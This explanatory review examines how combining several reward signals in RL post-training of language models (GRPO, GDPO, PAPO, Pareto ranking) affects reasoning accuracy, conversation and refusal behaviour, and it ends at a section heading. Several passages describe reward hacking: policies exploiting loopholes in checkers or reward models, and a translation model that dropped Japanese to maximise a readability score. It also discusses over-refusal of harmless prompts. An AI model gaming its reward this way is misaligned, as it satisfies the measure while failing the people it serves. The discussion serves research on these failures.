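# Do Gains in Reasoning Accuracy from Multi-Evaluator Rewards Cost Dialogue Quality and Safety?

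## What is rewarded, what might be lost, and how each is measured

Developers turn a large language model into a chat assistant in two phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The evaluator may be a fixed rule, an answer checker, a reward model trained on human preferences, or another language model acting as judge. A multi-evaluator reward combines two or more of these. Developers often use such rewards to improve reasoning, which in practice means performance on mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a program can check. It is an open question whether the gains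 in accuracy make the model worse at ordinary conversation or at handling harmful requests.

Suppose a model receives two prompts. The first asks how many pencils remain after a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 59. The second asks for a text message that will trick an elderly woman into revealing her bank codes. A short program can compute the reward for the pencil problem by finding the last number in the response and comparing it with 25. A response that reaches 25 after three pages of rambling gets the same reward as a clear one of two lines. The scam request has no correct number, so the program can't score it, and developers who train only for correct answers leave such prompts out. But the same weights produce both responses, so an update that improves the model's arithmetic also slightly changes how it handles the scam request, and the reward doesn't control the direction of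 that change. The model may continue to refuse, comply more readily, or start refusing harmless messages as well, and developers need a separate measurement to find out which.

The worry has some basis. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reviewed papers up to June 2025 and concluded that leading reasoning models often have comparable or even greater vulnerabilities in safety, robustness and privacy. But finished models differ in data, size and training history, so comparing them doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Controlled experiments are better for this. Even so, a study that finds no drop on its safety tests gives little support to the claim that no loss occurred, unless there is good reason to think the tests could have detected a loss of realistic size.

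### From imitation to checked answers

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses from people or stronger models. Training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or fragment of a word) in those examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. SFT has no way to mark a response as bad, so developers need comparisons between responses to do that.

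Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons with the least machinery. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss for one item, equivalent to the form that Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $d(y)$ is the log-probability of response $y$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does. The basic method uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy generates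 no new responses during training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older than DPO and takes a longer route from the same kind of data. Developers first fit a reward model $R(x,y)$, usually a language model that outputs a single number, so that $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$ matches the probability that a human labeller prefers $y_w$. The policy then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushes the policy toward higher scores. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each step. The goal is to maximize

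$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the KL term is a cost for moving away from the reference model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this objective but replaces the reward model $R$ with a function that returns a constant when a program finds the response correct, and 0 otherwise. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the method under that name in *Tülu 3*, while building an open family of assistants, and set the constant to 10. They ran RLVR last, after SFT and DPO, on roughly 30,000 prompts, which consisted of grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH), and instructions with constraints that a program can check. A training set limited to responses a program can check would not include a request for a scam message.

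### GRPO and the KL penalty

PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward a half-finished response will earn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares responses with one another. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and an evaluator gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each response then has an advantage, a measure of how much better than its group it did:

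$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $s_r$. Training makes every token of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one round.

Suppose the policy answers the pencil problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 25, twice. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, each correct response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. The textbook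 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often take far more samples per prompt than other methods do because each advantage is measured relative to the other responses to the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run took 64 samples per prompt.

The formula does not require the evaluator to be a rule. The original GRPO runs scored responses with a learned reward model. The version typical of RLVR, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), gives 1 for a match with the known answer and 0 for anything else. Even this simple reward can have side effects. The standard objective averages over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, and a model can drift toward longer responses even though length is not rewarded. *A First-Principles Derivation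 of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists this length bias among GRPO's known distortions. The *DeepSeekMath* run raised scores on every benchmark its developers reported, including some outside the training data, but all of the reported benchmarks tested mathematics.

The main built-in brake on side effects is the KL penalty. For a given prompt it is

$$\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

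which is zero when policy and reference model agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, token by token. GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, which keeps the advantage calculation simple. Lambert and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta$ and found that lower ones let the policy drift further, and that more drift typically went with a lower average score across their whole set of tests.

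Training computes the penalty only on the prompts it uses. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty keeps the policy close to its reference on mathematics but does not directly limit changes in how it responds to the scam request. Some recipes omit the penalty altogether. Shen and colleagues describe a GRPO variant called DAPO that does so because long reasoning training should carry the policy far from its starting point. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for teaching models to use tools in mathematics, also omits it.

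### Kinds of evaluator, and why builders combine them

Rule-based evaluators take the least compute. They match a final answer, run code against tests, or check that the reasoning is between the right tags. They are precise within their domain but unreliable outside it, and a policy can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose by exploiting loopholes in the format or the test cases. Learned reward models can score open-ended writing, but they approximate human preferences from a finite set of comparisons, and a policy optimized against them for a long time tends to find responses that score well but serve the user badly. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to represent. A language model acting as a judge can grade almost any response, sometimes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one.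 Judges tend to favor long or flattering answers, and their grades can vary with the wording of their instructions.

Pan and colleagues add self-reward, in which the policy grades its own output, for instance by taking a majority vote among its answers. They rank the risk of reward hacking highest for self-reward, because errors compound from round to round, and lowest for rules. That ranking is a reviewer's judgement that no common experiment has tested, and it holds best where a rule checks everything the developer wants. An answer checker can reliably check whether the final answer is 25, but it doesn't check whether the explanation above it makes sense.

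So builders combine evaluators largely because each measures something the others miss. A checker can grade the pencils answer, a safety judge the scam answer, and a preference model the tone of both. Combining them also helps with a problem in GRPO. When every response to a hard problem is wrong, the checker gives them all zero and the prompt yields no update, whereas a graded score still separates the better attempts from the worse. Alibaba added a reward model's score to the correctness reward for its Qwen2.5-Math models to get this finer signal. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, had an accuracy reward and a format reward. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 combined verifiable rewards and learned reward models with a term for length. The Collaborative Reward Modeling study makes the boldest case for combining evaluators, reporting that a team of them improved reasoning while conversation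 and safety held up.

More evaluators do not necessarily help. Lambert and colleagues tested the simplest combination, adding a reward model's scores to the correctness reward while training on GSM8K. The correctness reward alone gave better GSM8K results, and the combination made the average across other tests noisier. They advised leaving the reward model's scores out. Shen and colleagues report a related observation by the developers of GLM-4.5V, a model trained with rewards for many domains at once, that a weak reward signal for one capability can disrupt training in the others.

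### Outcomes that can move separately

"Dialogue quality and safety" covers at least six outcomes. Refusal means declining a harmful request, and over-refusal means wrongly declining a harmless one. Helpfulness is whether the answer does what the user needs. Instruction following is narrower, and concerns whether the response meets requirements such as a word limit or format. The other two are fluency and conciseness. Some papers combine these outcomes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) treats conciseness as part of being helpful and polite refusal of dangerous requests as part of being harmless. Losses are easier to find when the outcomes are kept separate, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on another; for example, a model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate but is useless.

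Tests of refusal differ in what they count. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with its own classifier, a language model trained to decide whether a response actually carries out the requested harm. The share of responses that do is the attack success rate. Other researchers use a refusal classifier on the same requests, as Lambert and colleagues did with WildGuard on 321 HarmBench prompts. If a model tries to write the scam message but does it too badly to work, the response counts as harmless under the first method and as a failure to refuse under WildGuard. If reasoning training makes a model both more compliant and more competent, the harm classifier's results reflect both changes combined, while the refusal classifier's results reflect only the compliance.

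XSTest is the usual test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. Many reports give a single accuracy for the whole set. On that measure, a model that complies with every prompt scores 56 per cent and one that refuses every prompt scores 44 per cent. Both extremes therefore score poorly, but a change in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the model got better or worse on the safe prompts, the unsafe ones or both, so careful studies report accuracy for each group separately.

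IFEval tests instruction following with constraints that a program can verify. Chat quality needs a judge. In MT-Bench, a strong language model grades each reply from 1 to 10 across 80 two-turn conversations. AlpacaEval 2 uses prompts modelled on real use and reports how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a statistical correction for length because judges otherwise favour longer answers. Benchmarks seldom measure fluency and conciseness separately from the judge's overall preference. Because of the length correction, a model could also write much longer answers than before with little effect on its AlpacaEval score. Average response length is easy to report and would show this increase.

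Human raters are the obvious alternative, but they have limits too. Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models of different sizes in conversation. Ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the flat result to the contractors' training and incentives. A null result from raters like these would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

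The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model shows how far the outcomes can part. These are its scores just before and just after the RLVR stage:

| Test | What a higher score means | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | more correct answers | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | more constraints met | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | more wins, corrected for length | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HarmBench | more refusals of harmful requests | 94.4 | 94.7 |
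| XSTest | more correct choices between refusing and complying | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Do-Anything-Now | more refusals of jailbreak prompts | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Average of six safety tests | safer on the whole | 87.2 | 85.5 |

If Lambert and colleagues had reported only HarmBench and XSTest, the two best-known safety tests, safety would appear to have risen slightly along with reasoning. But the HarmBench change is one prompt and the XSTest change is four prompts out of 450, both well within chance. On jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals, the safety score fell by 23 prompts out of 300. That is about twice the standard error if the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, but it is only suggestive because it comes from one released model. The instruction-following gain is a trained effect rather than a side benefit, because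 RLVR trained on constraints of the same types as IFEval's and the developers picked the final checkpoint for its results on MATH and IFEval. They also saw runs that reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other measures, so the released model reflects their choice about how much of that loss to accept.

### What RewardBench tests

RewardBench, which is common in this literature, measures how well a model judges responses rather than how well it writes them. Each item has a prompt and two prewritten responses, and the model must score the better one higher. Random guessing gets half the items right. The items cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In the safety items, the better response is a refusal when the prompt is dangerous and a proper answer when it only looks dangerous.

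RewardBench therefore tests whether a model ranks a better answer above a worse one, not what the model itself writes. This is a reasonable test for choosing a reward model, but it is not enough to judge an assistant, because a model may well rank a refusal above a working scam message and still write the scam message when asked. Showing that training left an assistant's refusals intact requires responses from that assistant, not just a high safety score on RewardBench.

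### The alignment tax and other early findings

Researchers first studied the reverse trade-off. In 2021 and 2022, they worried that training a model to be helpful and safe would make it less capable, a loss they called the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues tested a mild intervention, a long prompt with fourteen example conversations. The prompt made small models write worse code but helped models with 13 and 52 billion parameters write better code. It also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, with no clear dependence on model size. The researchers cautioned that more intensive interventions might still reduce capability.

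Ouyang and colleagues found such a loss with RLHF. Their models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the commonsense test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these losses without lowering labellers' preference for the results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported severe losses in small models, but gains in their two largest models on tests without worked examples. They warned that conclusions drawn only from small models could mislead if applied to large ones, a warning that applies to much later work.

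All of this evidence is early and comes from models far weaker than today's, trained with preference-based rewards before answer checkers became common. It also concerns abilities that models lose when trained for good conduct. Newer experiments have found a related effect, the "safety tax", in which a reasoning model loses reasoning ability when developers train it for safety. The older results do not settle whether the reverse happens, with training for correct answers making a model worse at conversation or refusal.

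An early finding by Bai and colleagues bears more directly on rewards with several parts. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained preference models (later called reward models) on different mixtures of the two. A model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which means it systematically preferred the wrong response. Training on both kinds together largely solved the problem, and larger preference models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to lead into harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, Anthropic, used this difference as its point of comparison. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) returns to the tension between the two goals, studying it in the evaluators themselves.

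## Theory: how several scores become one training signal

GRPO needs a single advantage for each response, so a developer with several evaluators has to choose an aggregation, a rule that combines their scores. The usual choice is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

where $r_k$ is the score from evaluator $k$ and the developer sets the weight $w_k$ according to how much that score should matter. GRPO then normalizes the total within each group of responses, just as it would a single reward.

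Adding scores together sets how much of one quality can make up for a lack of another. With equal weights, a correct but rude answer and a wrong but polite one both score 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO must then give both answers the same advantage, because the update depends only on the total score. Shen and colleagues add that every method that uses a weighted sum must keep any one component from dominating the update.

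### What GRPO loses by normalizing the total

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *GDPO*. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, and two evaluators each award 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71, so a response that satisfies both evaluators gets no more credit than a response that satisfies only one.

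Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately and adds afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalization, across the whole training batch, keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Before that step, the two methods compare as follows:

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
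|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When two responses have totals of 0 and 2, the better one scores higher on both rewards and gets 0.71 from each. If the totals are 1 and 2, the responses tie on one reward, so that reward adds nothing.

GRPO loses the most information with two responses, because normalizing two numbers preserves only their order. In larger groups, normalizing also preserves the relative gaps between totals, so GRPO loses less. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and found that GDPO produces more, by a margin that grows with the number of responses and rewards. One of their examples is wrong, though. In it, three responses each total 1, because two earned only the first reward and the third earned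 only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say GDPO would not. But the two rewards are opposites in this group, so with equal weights their normalized values cancel and GDPO also gives zero.

In practice, GDPO's gains over GRPO are moderate. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the share of responses in the right format was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also tried a simpler fix, dropping the division by the standard deviation. This change also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but none of the resulting models' responses had the right format.

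### Scale, noise and double counting

Normalizing each reward separately also corrects for differences in scale. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a version of this method in *MO-GRPO* for that reason. They proved that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward that varies less has almost no effect on training.

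Their translation experiment shows how this can damage a model's writing. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability score varied more. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and sometimes stopped writing Japanese at all, returning simplified English with a readability score of 0.99. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent when the rewards were normalized separately. Two other models trained with GRPO still beat their untrained versions, so the damage depended on the model.

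*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, because GDPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives a reward extra weight on the prompts where that reward hardly varies. The effect is small for yes-or-no rewards but could be large for a preference model. If eight nearly identical answers get scores between 0.90 and 0.91, normalization stretches those differences to the same scale as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *DVAO* (2026) does the opposite and gives more weight to rewards that vary more within the group, treating low variance as noise. This protects against meaningless differences, but it brings back some of the dominance that Ichihara and colleagues wanted to remove.

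Separate normalization also leaves correlated rewards correlated. Olaleye and colleagues work out how strongly each normalized reward $\hat{A}_k$ moves with the combined advantage. When $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$,

$$\text{Cov}(A, \hat{A}_k) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \rho_{jk}$$

If correctness has weight 1.0, length has weight 0.3 and their correlation is 0.5, their effective weights are 1.15 and 0.80, so length has about 70 per cent as much influence as correctness, instead of 30 per cent. Two judges that both reward a warm tone would count it twice in the same way. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is an error depends on what the developer means by a weight. Their correction removes the correlation before adding the rewards, but it can also penalize the reward with the smaller weight. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this starts once the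 correlation passes 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format were almost the same signal, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool-calling runs with three rewards, the correction raised the training reward by 3.8 per cent, but accuracy on held-out problems did not improve.

### Why weights do not fix priorities

Lowering the weight on a secondary reward to protect the main one may have little effect until the weight is quite low. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Models learned to shorten their answers much faster than they learned to get them right. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. They then kept the correctness weight at 1.0 and lowered the length weight for a 7-billion-parameter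 model. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult American competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly started to write longer answers again only at 0.25.

The GRPO formula is part of the reason. On a hard problem, all eight responses may be wrong, in which case only the length reward varies. GRPO divides the differences in total reward by their standard deviation. Both are proportional to the length weight, so it cancels, and a weight of 0.25 gives exactly the same advantages as 1.0. Under GDPO, the weight still affects the advantages within the group, but such a prompt still pushes the model only toward brevity.

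Refusals have the same problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward. If the policy gives a safe response with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the model refuses a prompt 5 per cent of the time, only about a third of groups of eight responses contain both refusals and unsafe responses. Almost all the others are entirely unsafe, and GRPO gives their responses zero advantage, just as it does for a group of eight proper refusals. In their experiments, half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

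Their runs used only one reward. If a developer adds a helpfulness score to the reward, that score alone decides the update in an all-unsafe group. For the scam message, training would reinforce whichever of the eight harmful drafts scored highest on helpfulness, however heavily the developer weighted safety.

### Gating, and what it discards

Gating makes a secondary reward conditional on the primary one. In the form Liu and colleagues give,

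$$r_{\text{secondary}} \leftarrow \begin{cases} r_{\text{secondary}} & \text{if } r_{\text{primary}} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is a threshold. With correctness as the primary reward, a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also right, so the model can no longer collect points for brief wrong answers.

Gating the length reward worked better than changing the weights. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B started at 55.4 per cent accuracy. GDPO training lowered this to 53.1 per cent with the plain length reward but raised it to 57.7 per cent with the gated one. Gating also increased the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. It helped GRPO less, raising accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, with 29.2 per cent of answers over the limit.

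A gate also removes information. All responses that fail the primary test get the same secondary score, so the model learns nothing from the difference between a clear wrong answer and a rambling one. Gating removes the most information on hard prompts, where most responses fail. If the developer gates helpfulness on safety, a group of responses that are all unsafe produces no update. This prevents training from reinforcing the most helpful harmful answer, but it does not teach the model to refuse. Gating also makes the rewards rise and fall together, which adds to the double counting that Olaleye and colleagues describe.

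### Advantage priority inversion

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call the failure that gating tries to prevent "advantage priority inversion". It occurs when a conflicting secondary reward is strong enough to outweigh the primary reward and flip the sign of the combined advantage. Training then discourages a response that the primary reward favours, or encourages one that it disfavours.

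For example, a group of eight answers to a hard mathematics problem might include two correct ones, one of which is the only answer over the length limit. As in the pencil example, the correctness advantage is +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Because seven of the eight answers are within the limit, the length advantage is only +0.38 for a short answer but −2.65 for the long one. The long correct answer therefore has a total advantage of 1.73 − 2.65, or about −0.91, while each of the six short wrong answers has −0.20. Training would suppress the long correct answer more strongly than any of the wrong ones.

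Yuan and colleagues' method, primary advantage policy optimization (PAPO), treats agreement and conflict differently. If the two advantages have the same sign, or either is zero, PAPO adds them as usual:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $A_{\text{pri}}$ comes from the primary reward, $A_{\text{aux}}$ comes from the secondary (auxiliary) one, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the signs conflict, PAPO shrinks the primary advantage instead:

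$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha |A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}| + \epsilon}\right)\right]$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For positive inputs the tanh function stays between 0 and 1, so the bracket is always positive and the secondary reward can shrink the primary advantage but never reverse it. For the eight answers above, with $\alpha = 1$ and before any final rescaling, the rules give:

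| Answer | GRPO on the total | Separate normalization | Separate, with gated length | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short (one) | +2.65 | +2.11 | +4.38 | +2.11 |
| Correct but long (one) | −0.38 | −0.91 | +1.35 | +0.16 |
| Wrong but short (six) | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.96 | −0.25 |

GRPO ranks the long correct answer level with the wrong ones. Separate normalization, which was meant to improve on GRPO, ranks it last. Gating and PAPO both rank it above the wrong ones.

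PAPO guarantees that a response the primary reward favours never ends up with a lower advantage than one it disfavours. It doesn't guarantee the sign of the advantage, because it centres the combined advantages on the group mean, which can turn a small positive value negative. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the primary reward doesn't distinguish between responses. If all eight answers are wrong, the primary advantage is zero and only the secondary one remains, so PAPO reinforces the shorter wrong answers where a gate would do nothing. Yuan and colleagues count this extra signal as a benefit. That seems right if the secondary reward measures clarity, but less so if safety is the primary reward and every response is harmful.

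### When a length reward costs accuracy

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 competition problems, with correctness as the primary reward and an 8,000-token limit as the secondary one. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, first with a single deterministic answer per problem and then with several randomly sampled answers. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of answers within the limit, both in per cent:

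| Training | Accuracy, deterministic | Within limit, deterministic | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.4 | 56.7 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| GRPO on the sum | 51.0 | 81.2 | 52.5 | 96.9 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 | 52.3 | 97.7 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 89.9 |
| PPO on the sum | 43.6 | 76.9 | 50.1 | 95.1 |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6 | 80.3 | 59.1 | 83.4 |

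Here the length reward damaged correctness, whereas the usual worry is that rewarding correct answers damages something else. GRPO training included a reward for correct answers, yet the model became less accurate than it was before training. PAPO used the same rewards, data and settings and gained 6.5 points, so the problem was how GRPO combined the two rewards, not the length reward itself. The comparison has no run trained on correctness alone, so it does not show how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

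The size of the accuracy drop under GRPO is uncertain because AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have only 30 problems each, and four fewer correct answers across the two tests explain almost all of the 2.4-point fall in the deterministic average. But Liu and colleagues also found a drop when they trained three models with a plain length reward and sampled 16 answers per AIME problem. All three models lost between 5 and 9 points under GRPO, and GDPO reduced the drop without eliminating it. On easier benchmarks the same models mostly held steady or improved, which makes sense if hard problems need longer reasoning.

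PAPO's advantage also depends on whether answers are deterministic or sampled. With deterministic answers, it beat GRPO on both accuracy and length. With sampled answers, it was still 7.5 points more accurate, but more of its answers ran over the length limit, so the higher accuracy came with some loss of brevity. Its accuracy lead on the two largest benchmarks, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, shrank from 4–6 points to about 1.5. The GDPO run probably doesn't test gating, because the description of its set-up mentions separate normalization but no gate. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, it was gating that raised accuracy above the base model's.

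### Tests with safety as the primary reward

Most tests of these aggregation methods use length, format or tool use as the second objective, rather than conversation or refusal. These objectives are convenient because a program can score them. But a length limit is a poor substitute for a safety judge, whose scores are noisy and whose mistakes can lead to refusals of harmless requests.

One of Yuan and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They trained two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on BeaverTails-V, a set of about 30,000 response pairs labeled separately for safety and helpfulness. A cost model scored safety, the primary reward, and a reward model scored helpfulness. The researchers started from an existing method, Safe RLHF-V, and replaced only its rule for combining the two scores with PAPO. They tested the models on held-out BeaverTails-V prompts and on MM-SafetyBench,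 which has 5,040 text-image pairs covering 13 kinds of risky request. PAPO improved safety on both while keeping helpfulness high. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it had the best safety scores of all the methods compared and the best or nearly the best helpfulness.

This is evidence that protecting the primary reward can work with learned safety scores. It provides little evidence about reasoning, because the training had no reward for correct answers. The effect on over-refusal is also unknown, because both test sets consist of safety-related prompts and the experiment had no separate test on harmless requests that merely look dangerous. PAPO's rule makes over-refusal worth checking. When safety is primary, a choice that the cost model rates as slightly safer keeps a positive advantage before centring, however much less helpful it is. A small error in the cost model could therefore outweigh a large and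 correct helpfulness signal, which would likely lead to needless refusals.

### Ranking responses instead of adding scores

All the rules so far combine the scores into a sum or something close to it. An alternative is Pareto dominance, where one response dominates another if it scores at least as high on every evaluator and higher on at least one. If each response scores higher than the other on some evaluator, the rule leaves them unranked.

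*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three programs and three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 dominates program 3. Program 2 is not comparable with either, because it passes only the test that both others fail. A reward for passing every test would give all three programs zero. A reward for the share of tests passed would rank program 1 above program 2, although nobody has said that the first two tests matter more than the third.

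Their method, POLPO, turns such comparisons into a training loss. Like DPO, it scores each response by its probability under the policy relative to the reference model. Training then raises the total probability of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons. In the example of the three programs, program 1 must rank above program 3, but program 2 can rank anywhere. Program 2's score cancels out, and the loss reduces to DPO's loss for programs 1 and 3.

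On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B passed every test on 44.7 per cent of problems after POLPO training. The figure was 42.5 per cent after GRPO training on the share of tests passed and 36.5 per cent after GDPO, so normalizing scores separately doesn't always beat summing them. On instructions with up to five constraints, POLPO met all the constraints in 61.3 per cent of cases, compared with 57.1 per cent for GRPO. Ordinary DPO on the same Pareto comparisons reached 61.0 per cent, which suggests that most of the gain there came from the comparisons rather than the new loss.

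A further test combined mathematics with instruction following by running Qwen3-0.6B on 420 problems with extra requirements, with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode. Without reasoning, POLPO met all the requirements on 81.4 per cent of problems, compared with 55.7 per cent for GRPO with a reward for passing every check. But POLPO solved 26.9 per cent of the problems, 19 fewer than GRPO, which solved 31.4 per cent. With reasoning on, POLPO did better on both measures. A method can therefore improve one objective and worsen another even when its loss doesn't specify a trade-off.

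The main weakness is that a group with no dominant response produces no update. For example, neither a correct but rude answer nor a polite but wrong one dominates the other. The problem grows as developers add evaluators, because dominance becomes rarer. If responses pass each check independently half the time, one of two responses dominates the other in about 62 per cent of pairs with two checks, but in only 11 per cent with ten. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) instead sorts each group into Pareto ranks based on accuracy and economical tool use, then derives GRPO advantages from the ranks. *GPDPO* (2026) uses Pareto comparisons as a supplement, to recover some signal from responses that a filter has removed because their rewards conflict.

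### Weighting safety rules by their entropy

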